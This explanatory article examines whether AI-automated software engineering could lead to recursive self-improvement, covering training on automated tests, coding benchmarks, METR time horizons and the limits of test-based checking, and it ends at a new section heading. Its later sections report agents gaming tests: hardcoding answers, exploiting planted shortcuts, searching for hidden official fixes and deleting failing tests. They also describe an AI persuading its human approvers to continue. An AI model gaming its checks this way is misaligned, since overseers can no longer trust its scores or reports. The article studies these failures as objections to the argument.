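# Recursive self-improvement through automated software engineering: the argument, the evidence and the objections

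## The argument in five premises

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which an AI system improves itself or its successors, and the improved system is better at making the next improvement. It was a thought experiment for decades, but became a practical question when AI companies began using their own models to write their software. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark reported in June 2026 that Anthropic's model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase. Some of an AI company's code trains its next model. Whether this could become a loop that needs less and less human work depends on several claims, and the evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

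### What building a frontier model involves

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time. Today these are very large neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report from Google DeepMind, describes how developers usually build them. In the first stage, called pretraining, the developer trains the network to predict human-written text, adjusting the parameters to reduce its errors. In later stages the model learns to follow instructions and to earn rewards on tasks by trial and error. These later stages have begun to use as much computing power as pretraining, or more. The developer then freezes the parameters and gives the model tools, search and extra time to reason.

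Anthropic divides the human work around this recipe into engineering and research. Engineers write the code, set up the infrastructure and oversee the training. Researchers decide which experiments to run, interpret the results and work out what to try next. For example, someone might suspect that a different mix of training data would make a model better at arithmetic. Someone then edits the program that assembles the data, trains one small model on the old mix and one on the new, compares their test scores, and judges whether the idea is worth a larger run. The highest-level decision is which direction to pursue, including whether to work on arithmetic at all.

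Nearly all of these steps are done through code. Programs define the network, clean the data, spread the work over thousands of chips and score the result. Together with the data, settings and machines, these programs make up the training pipeline, which turns computing power into a trained model. A research idea doesn't affect the model until someone writes it into that pipeline. The few exceptions are large. Chips and electricity come from factories and power stations, and a judgement about what to try next is not itself code, although it is usually turned into code later.

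### What counts as recursive

Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas*, write the loop down compactly. Let *A*ₜ be the AI system after *t* rounds of improvement. It consists of a model and its scaffold, the ordinary program around the model that gives it prompts, tools and memory. A procedure *U* turns each version into the next:

*A*ₜ₊₁ = *U*(*A*ₜ)

The procedure *U* generates a candidate change, gathers feedback on it, and then decides whether to keep it. The process is recursive because the system helps carry out *U*, so a change to the system can affect how well the next round goes. Without that link, the improvement is only repeated, as when a knife is sharpened on a whetstone that stays the same.

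Some recent robotics work shows the difference between improving programs and improving the way a model writes them. In the experiments of *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026), a general-purpose model wrote small programs for a simulated robot to stack bowls or hang up a mug, then repaired them over several rounds. In all eight controlled trials, the repaired programs did better on average than newly written ones on test layouts the model had never seen. The paper does not claim that the model's way of writing programs improved.

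It is also possible to automate every step without achieving recursion. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, the AI researcher Vincent Conitzer (2026) describes asking a commercial AI system, in a single prompt, to train as large a language model as it could. The system trained one from scratch with no further help, and when Conitzer asked for improvements, it tried a range of them, some apparently successful. But the new model was far weaker than the system that had built it, so it could not have taken over the work of building models.

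Three other things are often called recursive self-improvement. The most common is a system that drafts an answer, criticises the draft and revises it. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, points out that the improvements are lost when the session ends, because the model itself hasn't changed.

Training a system on data it produced itself is a harder case, because the gain stays in the parameters. DeepMind's AlphaZero reached superhuman strength at chess, shogi and Go by learning from games against itself. Genewein and colleagues count this as a data-driven kind of recursive improvement, with some justification, because a stronger player produces better games to learn from. But the learning program stayed as people wrote it, and skill at Go doesn't help a system rewrite it.

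AI can assist researchers without recursively improving itself. A faster compiler also speeds up AI research, and nobody calls that recursive self-improvement. Assistance becomes recursive only when it produces a better model that then helps more. The share of code that AI writes is not enough to show whether this is happening.

Companies use the term "recursive self-improvement" differently. *RSI Is the New AGI* quotes OpenAI as seeing "early signs" of it in today's systems. Anthropic reserves the term for a system that can design and develop its own successor with full autonomy, and says "We are not there yet". Both can be right, because OpenAI's usage fits a loop that still involves people, while Anthropic's describes one that runs without them. The definition at the start of this section covers both uses and treats the amount of human work as a matter of degree.

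### From proof to test

The statistician I. J. Good made the classic argument in 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every human being in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind, and that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need to make.

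Good's argument is short because he defines his starting point as a machine that already surpasses people at every intellectual activity. His step from better machines to an explosion also assumes that machines get better at finding improvements at least as fast as improvements get harder to find. The argument from software engineering starts with a machine that is good at one intellectual activity, so it needs more premises to reach the same conclusion.

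Good did not say how a machine would determine that a change to itself was an improvement. Jürgen Schmidhuber's *Gödel Machines* (2003) gave a strict answer, which is to require a proof. A Gödel machine is a theoretical design for a program with two parts, one that acts in the world and one that searches for proofs. Its starting code contains axioms describing the hardware, the program itself, what its designers know of the environment, and a measure of success. This measure is typically the total reward the machine can expect over its remaining lifetime, taking into account the computation it uses. The proof searcher generates pairs of possible rewrites and candidate proofs until it proves that making a particular rewrite now leads to higher expected success than leaving the code as it is. The machine then carries out that rewrite, which may replace any part of the program, including the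 proof searcher.

This standard is stricter than it looks because a machine that leaves its code alone continues to search, so the proof has to show that making the rewrite now is better than waiting for a better one. This allowed Schmidhuber to prove that each accepted rewrite is the best available, relative to the axioms and the machine's resources. But the machine must ignore every improvement whose benefit it cannot prove. Gödel's incompleteness theorem implies that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, and a real machine would run out of time and memory long before reaching that limit.

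Language models pose a more basic difficulty, because nobody has axioms that could prove a new data mix improves arithmetic. People find out by training a model and testing it. Current systems therefore keep the loop but replace Schmidhuber's proof with a test. The Darwin Gödel Machine, an agent that edits its own program, checks each edit on coding benchmarks, according to *Dalek* (2026). A test can accept useful changes that no one could prove useful. But it covers only the cases it contains, and it compares a change only with the current version, not with everything the system might find later. These systems therefore lose the guarantee that a proof provided, and their improvement depends on the quality of their tests.

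### The premises and what each one carries

The argument from automated software engineering to recursive self-improvement runs as follows.

1. AI can take over software engineering, because machines can check the results.
2. The work it takes over includes the code and training pipelines of AI systems themselves.
3. Faster engineering makes AI research as a whole faster.
4. The gains outrun the rising difficulty of further progress and the limits on computing power.
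5. AI can take over the work that is still left to people, too.

If all five hold, each generation of AI builds a better one with less and less human work.

A hypothetical example shows why each premise matters. A company has a program that trains a test model in ten hours. The company gives the program to an agent, a language model that runs commands and edits files step by step until a task is done, and asks it to make training faster without losing quality. The agent finds that the chips sit idle while data loads, fixes this, and cuts the run to five hours. Researchers now try twice as many ideas in the same time. One idea yields a better model, which becomes the next agent and finds a speed-up that the previous agent had missed.

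If machine checking fails, people have to read every change before they can trust it, so the loop can run only as fast as they read. For example, an agent might return a five-hour program that silently skips half the data without any automatic test catching it.

If checking works but the agent can handle only ordinary software, the company gets cheaper websites and billing systems, but its training program still takes ten hours. The company might spend the savings on more chips, but that is a much slower way to get a better model.

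Automating engineering may not speed up research much, even if the automation works perfectly. Suppose researchers spend one day of a five-day week writing and running code, and the rest deciding what to test and arguing about the results. Even an agent that wrote and ran code instantly would only reduce the same work to four days, making research 1.25 times as fast.

Premise 4 is about what happens after the first success. Suppose the agents raise the program's speed by 50% in the first round, 25% in the second, 12.5% in the third, and keep halving the gain. Even after infinitely many rounds, the program is less than 2.4 times as fast as it was at the start. A steady 10% gain per round passes that mark in the tenth round and has no ceiling. Both series consist of real improvements made by better systems, but only the second is an explosion. Genewein and colleagues allow that growth could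 even be faster than exponential, but note that friction in finite systems usually turns such growth into an S-curve. They say it is unknown when growth would begin to slow for automated AI research.

Finally, suppose every premise holds except premise 5, that AI takes over the remaining human work. People would still choose each target, so the loop could advance only as often as they made decisions. Most of the acceleration would remain, though, because each decision would set far more work in motion than it does today. Anthropic thinks current evidence points to a future of this kind, in which development is largely automated while people set directions and judge results.

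Premise 5 is also harder to support than it may seem, because the reasoning behind premise 1 does not simply carry over. Software work can be automated where a program can score the result. Chen and colleagues divide setting research directions into a verification problem, which better checking would help solve, and an earlier problem of choosing what deserves evaluation, which it would not.

### How far the loop has closed

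Several groups have tried in 2026 to grade how much of the loop runs without people. Chen and colleagues classify systems by who or what validates each improvement. With a human *in* the loop, a person reviews each change. With a human *on* the loop, an automatic signal such as a test result drives the improvement, while people audit the outcomes and control deployment. In a closed loop, the system generates, validates and applies its changes with no human review. Nearly all the papers in their survey describe systems with a human on the loop, but they warn that the most advanced work happens inside companies, and outsiders see only what those companies publish.

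Other scales grade responsibility instead of validation. *ZGCM-1* (2026), which describes an open model for mathematics and search, uses five levels, from AI that helps with single steps to AI that sets its own research objectives. At the fourth level, AI plans, executes and iterates alone, but people still define the goal. Nine of the people who had just built the model rated eleven kinds of task in their own work on this scale. In their opinion, there was much more room for autonomy in operations than in design.

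Yi Duan and colleagues also use five levels in their September 2026 paper, *The last AI built by humans*. According to *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026), these levels are based on what the system controls: task execution, strategy, the experience it learns from, its adaptation in use and, finally, the improvement mechanism that later versions inherit. The scale Roman Yampolskiy proposed in 2015 is based only on the improvement mechanism. Weak self-improvement raises performance within a fixed method and runs into diminishing returns, while strong self-improvement raises the ability to improve. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) finds no deployed system that has convincingly achieved strong self-improvement.

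People can have a formal role in the loop but less control than that role suggests. Conitzer considers an AI that does all the work while people supply hardware and approve each step. These people may stop understanding what they approve and carry on because the AI argues that continuing is safe. Conitzer notes that judges already tend to defer to simple risk scores in bail decisions, and that a superhuman system would be harder to contradict. Such a loop would still count as having a human in it on Chen and colleagues' scale.

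Anthropic describes five stages in its own history. Until 2023, people wrote the code and documents themselves. Then they pasted short snippets from chatbots into their editors. From 2025, coding agents wrote and edited whole files. In the stage labelled "today", agents run code and delegate hours of work to other agents. The last stage, "closing the loop", in which agents build and train models themselves, is dated "20XX?".

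Anthropic places itself one stage short of the end and thinks AI mainly lacks judgement in choosing goals. The researcher Zitong Yang, whom Der Spiegel (2026) interviewed that summer, gave a similar reason for not calling this genuine recursive self-improvement, because people still decide which part of the code the AI should improve. Yang added that AI is not yet good enough at evaluating its own results, so developers have to check its code line by line. This second reason is also an objection to premise 1, which proponents usually treat as the safest.

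## Automated tests as a training signal for coding

Premise 1 is that AI can take over software engineering because machines can check the results. Programmers automated much of this checking long before language models existed. They write unit tests, small programs that check whether a piece of code gives the required result, and rerun them after each change. AI developers also use these tests as a training signal. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and a training program makes the behaviour that earned high scores more likely. When tests supply the scores, people don't have to read the attempts to grade them.

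### One bug and eight attempts

Suppose a calendar program crashes when a user adds one month to 31 January, instead of returning the last day of February. To train a model on this bug, a developer takes the program's repository (the folder that holds its code and change history) and adds a description of the bug and two sets of tests. Together these make a verifiable environment, which is a task packaged with a program that scores any attempt automatically.

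The first set contains tests that fail now and must pass after the repair, including one that adds a month to 31 January and expects the end of February. The second set contains perhaps several hundred tests that pass now and must keep passing, covering cases such as leap years and time zones. An agent could pass the whole second set by doing nothing, so the first set is needed to check that it fixed the bug. The second set is needed to detect a repair that fixes January but breaks the other months.

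The agent reads the description, searches the code, reproduces the crash, edits a file and stops when it judges the job done. It usually can't see the tests used to score it. The scoring program then runs both sets of tests on the edited code and gives a score of 1 if they all pass and 0 otherwise.

A single score is hard to learn from, because a pass means little on an easy task and a lot on a hard one. Zhihong Shao and colleagues introduced a widely used solution in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), originally for mathematics: compare several attempts at the same task. A model chooses its words partly at random, so eight attempts from the same starting point take different paths. Suppose two of them pass. The mean score is 0.25 and the standard deviation, a measure of how far the scores spread around the mean, is about 0.43. Each attempt gets a weight:

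weight = (score − mean score) / standard deviation

Each pass gets a weight of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. For every attempt, the training program calculates which small changes to the model's parameters would make that attempt's text and commands more probable. It multiplies these changes by the attempt's weight, adds up the results for all the attempts, and adjusts the parameters slightly in the resulting direction. The model becomes somewhat more likely to do what it did in the two successful attempts, and less likely to do what it did in the other six. If only one attempt had passed, its weight would have been about +2.65, so training reinforces a solution more strongly when the model rarely finds it.

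If all eight attempts pass or all eight fail, every score equals the mean and the model learns nothing. This happens often when a task is much too easy or too hard for the model. A model that solves a task one time in a hundred will fail all eight attempts about 92% of the time, wasting the computing power spent on them. At one success in four, only about 10% of such groups are wasted, and at one in two, fewer than 1%. Useful tasks are therefore neither too easy nor too hard. As the model improves, it gradually comes to solve its older training tasks every time, so developers need a continuing supply of harder ones.

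The signal is also crude, because the same weight applies to everything the agent did in an attempt. If a successful agent spent half its time reading an irrelevant file, the update reinforces that as well. These errors average out only over many attempts, and automated tests make it practical to score that many. A reviewer who spent ten minutes on each of eight attempts at 10,000 tasks would need more than six working years, while a computer can run many test suites at once, each often within minutes.

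Research shows the same dependence on checking. Chen and colleagues find that training a model on its own attempts works where answers can be checked, as in code and mathematics, and degrades where they cannot. They rank improvement signals from formal verifiers, such as proof checkers, down to a model's unaided opinion of its own work, and find that demonstrated self-improvement is stronger with higher-ranked signals. Without outside feedback, language models largely fail to correct their own reasoning and sometimes make their answers worse.

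### Making tasks in bulk

The history of existing software is a large source of coding tasks. Carlos Jimenez, John Yang and colleagues showed how to extract them in *SWE-bench* (2023), a benchmark whose design other groups have since copied for training. They collected about 90,000 pull requests (proposed code changes) from 12 popular Python projects and kept those that the maintainers had accepted, that resolved a reported problem and that altered the tests. They then ran the tests on the code before and after each change, and discarded the changes that did not make any failing test pass. This left 2,294 tasks, each with evidence that it is solvable because a person had already solved it.

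Mining a project's history for tasks is laborious because old code often needs old versions of other software to run, so someone has to reconstruct a working setup for many different points in that history. *SWE-smith* (2025), by John Yang and colleagues, instead sets up one working version of a project and then introduces bugs into it. A language model may rewrite a function badly, or an ordinary program may delete a line or flip a condition. Other methods undo an old fix or combine several bugs. A bug becomes a task only if it makes at least one existing test fail.

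The method produced about 50,000 tasks from 128 repositories. Yang and colleagues then had a stronger model attempt some of the tasks, and trained a model of 32 billion parameters on about 5,000 of the successful attempts. The trained model solved 40.2% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a screened subset of SWE-bench, the best result for an open model at the time. The training used imitation rather than reinforcement learning, so the tests served only to select which attempts to imitate, without a human having to read them.

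A third approach lets the model set its own tasks. Yuxiang Wei and colleagues describe it in *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (December 2025). One model plays two roles. As the setter, it inserts a bug into a real codebase and supplies tests that expose it. As the solver, it receives those tests, tries to repair the code, and earns a reward if the tests pass. The setter earns most for bugs that the solver can fix but seldom does, and loses reward if every attempt succeeds or none does. This pushes task difficulty towards the range where some attempts succeed and others fail, so that comparing them provides a training signal. That range shifts as the solver improves.

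Over the course of training, the model's score rose by 10.4 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified and by 7.8 on the harder SWE-Bench Pro. It also stayed ahead of a comparison model trained on tasks derived from human bug reports, even though the benchmarks describe bugs in ordinary language and the self-play used no such descriptions. As with AlphaZero, people wrote the training program and the model did not change it. The model took over only the supply of tasks, which would otherwise limit how long such training can continue.

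Fixing bugs is still a small part of programming. To get larger tasks, developers can ask an agent to rebuild an existing program from a specification, then compare its behaviour with the original's. This idea is central to the case made by Mechanize, a company that builds training environments for AI developers, which argues that such environments are the route to automating programming completely. Its essay *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL* (2025) notes that developers used to tune a language model separately for each task, until OpenAI's GPT-3, trained on a very broad range of text, could pick up new tasks from a few examples. Mechanize expects a similar jump once developers apply reinforcement learning across thousands of varied environments instead of a narrow set. It estimates that this would require tasks that would take people about 10,000 years in total, roughly the effort that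 went into a product such as Windows Server 2008.

Mechanize has a commercial interest in this conclusion, and its analogy could fail for new software. When an agent rebuilds an existing program, the original fully defines correct behaviour. A programmer who builds something new has to decide much of this first, and an agent could become excellent at rebuilding programs without ever practising those decisions.

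### From SWE-bench to time horizons

The best model in the original SWE-bench paper, Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the tasks. Anthropic reports that models went from low single digits to saturating the benchmark, or scoring close to 100%, in two years. The scores aren't fully comparable, because most later ones are for SWE-bench Verified, the 500 tasks that remained after OpenAI had programmers remove vague or unfair ones in 2024. Even these include some faulty tests. But the change of tasks can't explain a rise this large.

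SWE-bench is also limited as a measure of premise 1 because its tasks are short. OpenAI's screeners estimated that only 45 of the 500 would take an experienced engineer more than an hour. A model could solve all 500 and still be unable to complete a task that would take an engineer a week.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures progress on longer tasks. Its time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI completes with a stated reliability, usually 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the method as it stood in May 2026. METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity as fast as they can. For most tasks, the human time is the geometric mean of the successful attempts. An agent then attempts each task six times, and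 METR fits a curve to its successes and failures. In one simple form, the curve is

*p*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

where *p* is the probability of success, *t* is the human time, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% horizon is *h*, because *p* is one half when *t* equals *h*. If β were 1, an agent with a 50% horizon of eight hours would have an 80% horizon of only two.

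A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people. Agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete. An agent's chance of success also varies among tasks of similar length, so it does not have an even chance on every two-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

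METR's first paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, slightly more than tripling each year. Anthropic puts the recent doubling time at about four months. It reports that Claude Opus 3 managed four-minute tasks in March 2024, Claude 3.7 Sonnet managed tasks of about an hour and a half a year later, and Claude Opus 4.6 managed 12-hour tasks a year after that. The METR paper had put Claude 3.7 Sonnet at about 50 minutes, so the trend is more reliable than any single value.

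By then, the tasks were becoming too easy to measure the models' time horizons precisely. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon. Cotra, who works at METR, had predicted in January that the longest horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours, but by March she thought this was much too low. In May, METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

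METR responded with a new suite of much longer tasks, which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) presented in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the latest models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons now double every 3.6 months, or grow tenfold per year. However, most of the human times in the new suite are estimates, because paying several experts to spend weeks on the same problem is expensive.

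In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves were less certain, because a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The growth rate could also be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger professionals, a possible bias that remains untested.

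Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, examined 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between tasks that take people two minutes and tasks that take them 30. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Frontier models went through the easier range between early 2024 and early 2025, which probably made progress in that year look faster than it was. This can't account for the growth from about an hour to about 12 hours in the following year, because the relation between human time and difficulty is close to regular in that range.

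A larger dispute is over what the horizons imply for ordinary work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares them with data that OpenAI and Google have published about tasks inside their own companies. At 80% reliability, Naam calculates horizons of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. Estimates derived from METR's chart for the same models are 33 and 41 times as long. Naam reconstructed those estimates from a capabilities index, a single score that combines many benchmarks, so the exact ratios are uncertain. METR would still expect some gap, because its tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria, and its human times come from people who are new to the project. An employee who knows the code is faster, and often gets requests that no program could score. METR found that agents do substantially worse when people judge the whole result than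 when a program scores it.

### Cheap and costly verification

If the ease of checking explains part of this gap, the tasks that are easiest to check should show much longer horizons than METR's average. *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, reports that they do. It focuses on software tasks that need few new ideas and whose results are easy and cheap to verify. As of 1 March 2026, Redwood put the 50% horizon on these tasks between a month and several years. Its best guess was about 20 times the horizon on METR's suite, compared with the factor of four it had previously expected, and it thought a factor of well over 100 plausible.

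According to Redwood, easy checking helps in two ways. During training, it gives the developer a signal to reinforce, as in the calendar example. When the agent is working, it lets the agent write its own tests, run them, fix whatever fails and continue until the budget runs out. Redwood therefore distinguishes tasks the agent can check itself from tasks only the developer can check during training, for instance against an answer the agent never sees. Redwood thinks performance drops more between these two kinds of task than between the second kind and tasks nobody can readily check. If so, an agent's ability to check its own work matters even more than whether developers could train on that kind of work.

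A simple calculation shows why self-checking helps so much on long tasks. Suppose an agent makes a fatal mistake in 1% of its steps. Its chance of completing a task falls to one half at about 69 steps. If tests let it catch and repair nine out of ten of those mistakes, its chance doesn't fall to one half until about 693 steps. As the share of unrepaired mistakes approaches zero, the length of task it can complete at that success rate grows without limit. Real mistakes aren't this uniform, but the calculation shows how horizons could grow faster than exponentially, which Redwood believes is already happening on these tasks. The argument applies only to mistakes that the tests can reveal.

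Redwood tried this on two software projects that it thought would take people between three and 30 years of work. After an hour or two of written guidance, and with occasional reminders to keep going, the agents completed what looked like three to 12 months of useful work on each. One result matched or beat a commercial product in some respects, but had bugs and lacked some features. The evidence is informal, since Redwood did not name the projects and judged the results itself. Redwood also gave the agents an AI research task where success was easy to measure, but people had already heavily optimised what the agents were trying to improve. The agents made between a few days' and slightly more than a week's progress on it, because they kept adjusting details instead of finding better ideas.

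It forecast that by the end of 2026, the 50% horizon on reasonably difficult tasks of the first kind would reach years to decades. METR's November result doesn't show whether this is right, because METR's suite includes other kinds of task. As a rough guide, 20 times a working week is about five months, and 100 times is about two years. For the forecast to be right, the gap would have to be near or above the top of the range that Redwood considered plausible in March.

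Redwood expected the 90% horizon to be far shorter, more like hours or days. A company might compensate for low reliability by running several agents and keeping a result that passes the tests. If each attempt independently had a 50% chance of success, at least one of four would succeed about 94% of the time. METR's results for GPT-5 suggest that repetition helps less than this, because the agent failed every attempt at about a third of the tasks near its horizon.

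Little of this applies to work that is hard or slow to judge. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) notes that reinforcement learning is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a research direction. One of METR's new tasks asked models to design an evaluation for METR's own research, and its staff judged none of the results useful. Faisal adds that Anthropic's Opus 5.5 was "borderline above the bar", while a year earlier every model had been clearly below it. Models are therefore improving here too, but from a much lower starting point.

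Redwood also thinks good judgement currently transfers poorly between domains, which is a problem for Mechanize's hope that broad training on checkable tasks will produce general skill. Even within software, Redwood found that design judgement was a major limit on the quality of agents' code when the specification was complete. The agents in its two large projects wrote low-quality code, although Redwood later developed methods that it thought would have made most of that code acceptable.

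## What passing the tests does not show

Redwood's agents did months of useful work but still wrote poor code. This points to the main objection to premise 1, that a pass rate is only a proxy. It measures how often code passes a particular set of tests, while engineers have to write code that works and that other people can maintain.

Even a one-line function can pass its tests and be wrong. Suppose a developer wants a function that identifies leap years and lists four tests: 2000 and 2024 are leap years, while 2023 and 2026 are not. An agent writes:

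```
def is_leap(year):
    return year % 4 == 0
```

This function returns true for any year divisible by four, so it passes all four tests. But a century year is a leap year only if it is also divisible by 400, so between 2000 and 2399 the function is wrong for three years, 2100, 2200 and 2300.

Another agent replaces the second line with `return year in (2000, 2024)`. This version also passes every test but gives 95 wrong answers over the same period. A training program that uses only the test scores reinforces both attempts equally. A third agent gets the whole rule right, but the maintainer rejects its code because the project already uses a standard library with a leap-year function.

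The tests can be faulty, a model can pass them without doing the task, and correct code can still be unacceptable. Researchers have measured all three problems.

### Faulty tests

In February 2026, OpenAI audited SWE-bench Verified, the screened set of 500 coding tasks. The audit, reported in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), covered the 138 tasks that OpenAI's model o3 did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each of these tasks, and they found serious faults in the tests or description of 59.4% of them, which is about 82 tasks, or a sixth of the whole benchmark.

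Most of these faults cause the tests to reject correct code. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests require a detail that is missing from the description. One task is to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints, but its tests require a function called `get_annotation`, so an agent that solves the problem with a function of any other name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests check for extra features. For example, one description covers a single bug in a mathematics function, but the tests also cover two others that the original programmer fixed at the same time.

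Such faults ought to make models look worse than they are, which would support premise 1. However, GPT-5.2 solved 31 faulty tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the description did not mention, and the model recalled it in its written reasoning from the software's later release notes. Every frontier model that OpenAI checked could reproduce the original fix, or exact details of the description, for some tasks. Passing such a test may show only that the answer was in the model's training data.

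OpenAI chose tasks that o3 often failed, so it was bound to find mostly tests that are too strict. A test that accepts wrong code makes a task easier to pass, so such tasks would rarely enter that sample. OpenAI later audited SWE-Bench Pro, the harder benchmark it had recommended as a replacement, and did find tests that accept wrong code. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks and that engineers judged 249 of those broken. For 9.4% of the benchmark, the engineers' most common verdict was that the tests checked too little, so an incomplete fix could pass.

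By the time OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro, frontier models' pass rate on it had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If about 30% of the tasks are broken, as OpenAI estimates, a model that passed 80.3% of them must have passed broken tasks that make up at least a tenth of the benchmark.

### Passing without doing the task

The function that lists 2000 and 2024 is an example of reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing what the score was meant to measure. *BAITBENCH* (2026) tested seven frontier agents on machine-learning tasks with made-up data and planted shortcuts to a higher score. The agents hacked the reward in 57.1% of runs. Prompts that stressed valid results lowered this by only 6.2 percentage points, and agents often submitted results that they had recognised as invalid. Because the shortcuts were planted, these figures give little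 indication of how often agents would encounter one in real work.

*Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) found that removing shortcuts doesn't stop models from looking for them. Gui took 20 difficult tasks from three large open-source projects, including the Linux kernel. The agents had no network access, and Gui had removed every later change from the projects' histories, so the official fixes were not there. Nearly every model still searched for them, first in the project's history and then elsewhere on the machine. The searches typically began after a legitimate attempt had stalled, and were rare on easy problems.

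Gui believes that models learned this habit from training tasks whose developers had accidentally left the answer in the history. This is plausible, because searching the history for a fix helps only if the fix is sometimes there. But Gui studied finished models and could not observe their training. The count also includes some actions that an engineer might take for other reasons, such as listing the installed libraries.

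A comparison of two related models gives more direct evidence that training matters. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites a benchmark on which DeepSeek-V3 exploited flaws in 0.6% of cases, while R1-Zero, a version of it trained with reinforcement learning, did so in 13.9%. The comparison covers only one family of models on one benchmark. The survey also warns against pooling rates from different tests, because the rates depend on factors such as whether the model can inspect the scoring code.

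### Code that a maintainer would refuse

For a project's maintainers, passing the tests is only one condition for accepting a change. METR (2026) asked four maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified to review 296 patches written by AI agents, most of which had passed the tests. The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI had written each patch. They also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had already accepted, and approved only 68% of them, so METR scaled the AI results to that baseline. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI patches that passed the tests. On average, the scaled acceptance rate was 24 percentage points below the benchmark score.

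The maintainers rejected some patches over style or the project's conventions, and others because they broke other code or did not fix the reported bug. METR helped the agents by telling the maintainers to ignore missing tests, but it put them at a disadvantage by giving each one a single attempt, while a human contributor can usually respond to a review and try again. METR therefore does not conclude that agents are incapable of writing acceptable code. The newest model it studied, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is also more than a year old.

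FrontierCode, a benchmark from the company Cognition, covers newer models and builds the maintainers' standards into the score. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes the first version, released in June. Maintainers of 36 open-source projects wrote the tasks and grading criteria, spending more than 40 hours on each task. A solution that fails any of the criteria marked as "blockers" scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the weighted share of all the criteria it meets.

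One task is to create a single function that prints all of a program's warnings. Claude Opus 4.8 sent the first line of a long warning through the new function but printed the remaining lines directly. The output is the same today, but if someone later changes where the function sends warnings, the first line will go to the new place and the rest to the old one. A maintainer who knows why the function exists can spot this problem, which a test of the program's current behaviour can't detect.

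Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (October 2026) added larger tasks and more requirements that an agent has to infer. For instance, if a request mentions a bug in one part of the code, a good solution also fixes the same bug in a neighbouring part. When the benchmark launched, Claude Opus 5.5 had the best score, 45.5%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 42.8%. Anthropic reported a score of 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2 when it announced that model in November.

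A solution that clears every blocker can still lose points on lesser criteria, so the share of solutions that clear every blocker is at least as high as the score and may be well above it. These scores therefore don't mean that maintainers would refuse half of the solutions. Cognition also sells a coding agent, Devin. The company keeps the tasks private to prevent models from training on them, so outsiders cannot check them. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* labels the previous version "Not enough info".

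### Why errors matter more in a loop

A bad patch harms the project that accepts it. When test scores are used in training, they also shape the next model, which may then write code and tests for its own successor.

The harm can grow as tasks get harder. Suppose a model solves an easy task honestly in 50% of its attempts and passes by cheating in another 2%. Cheats then make up about 4% of the rewarded attempts. If the model solves a hard task honestly in only 2% of its attempts and still passes by cheating in another 2%, cheats make up half. As developers move on to harder tasks, a larger share of the attempts they reinforce will be cheats, unless they also close the loopholes.

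A system that can edit its evaluator can raise its score without finding a loophole. If the leap-year tests included 2100, an agent could delete that test, and its score would rise from zero to one with the function unchanged. *Recursive Self-Improvement*, an essay on agents that edit their own scaffolds, argues that every convincing result so far has relied on a measure the system did not control. In the self-play training described earlier, for example, the model wrote its own tests, but the researchers measured its progress on outside benchmarks.

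A fixed evaluator can guide a system only towards what it already measures, so a system that keeps improving will eventually need harder tests. If the system writes those tests itself, as it would have to in a loop that runs without people, a rising score is no longer good evidence of improvement. Chen and colleagues therefore distinguish bounded refinement, which uses a fixed external evaluator, from open-ended self-improvement, in which the system also changes the criteria.

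### How cheating spreads between agents

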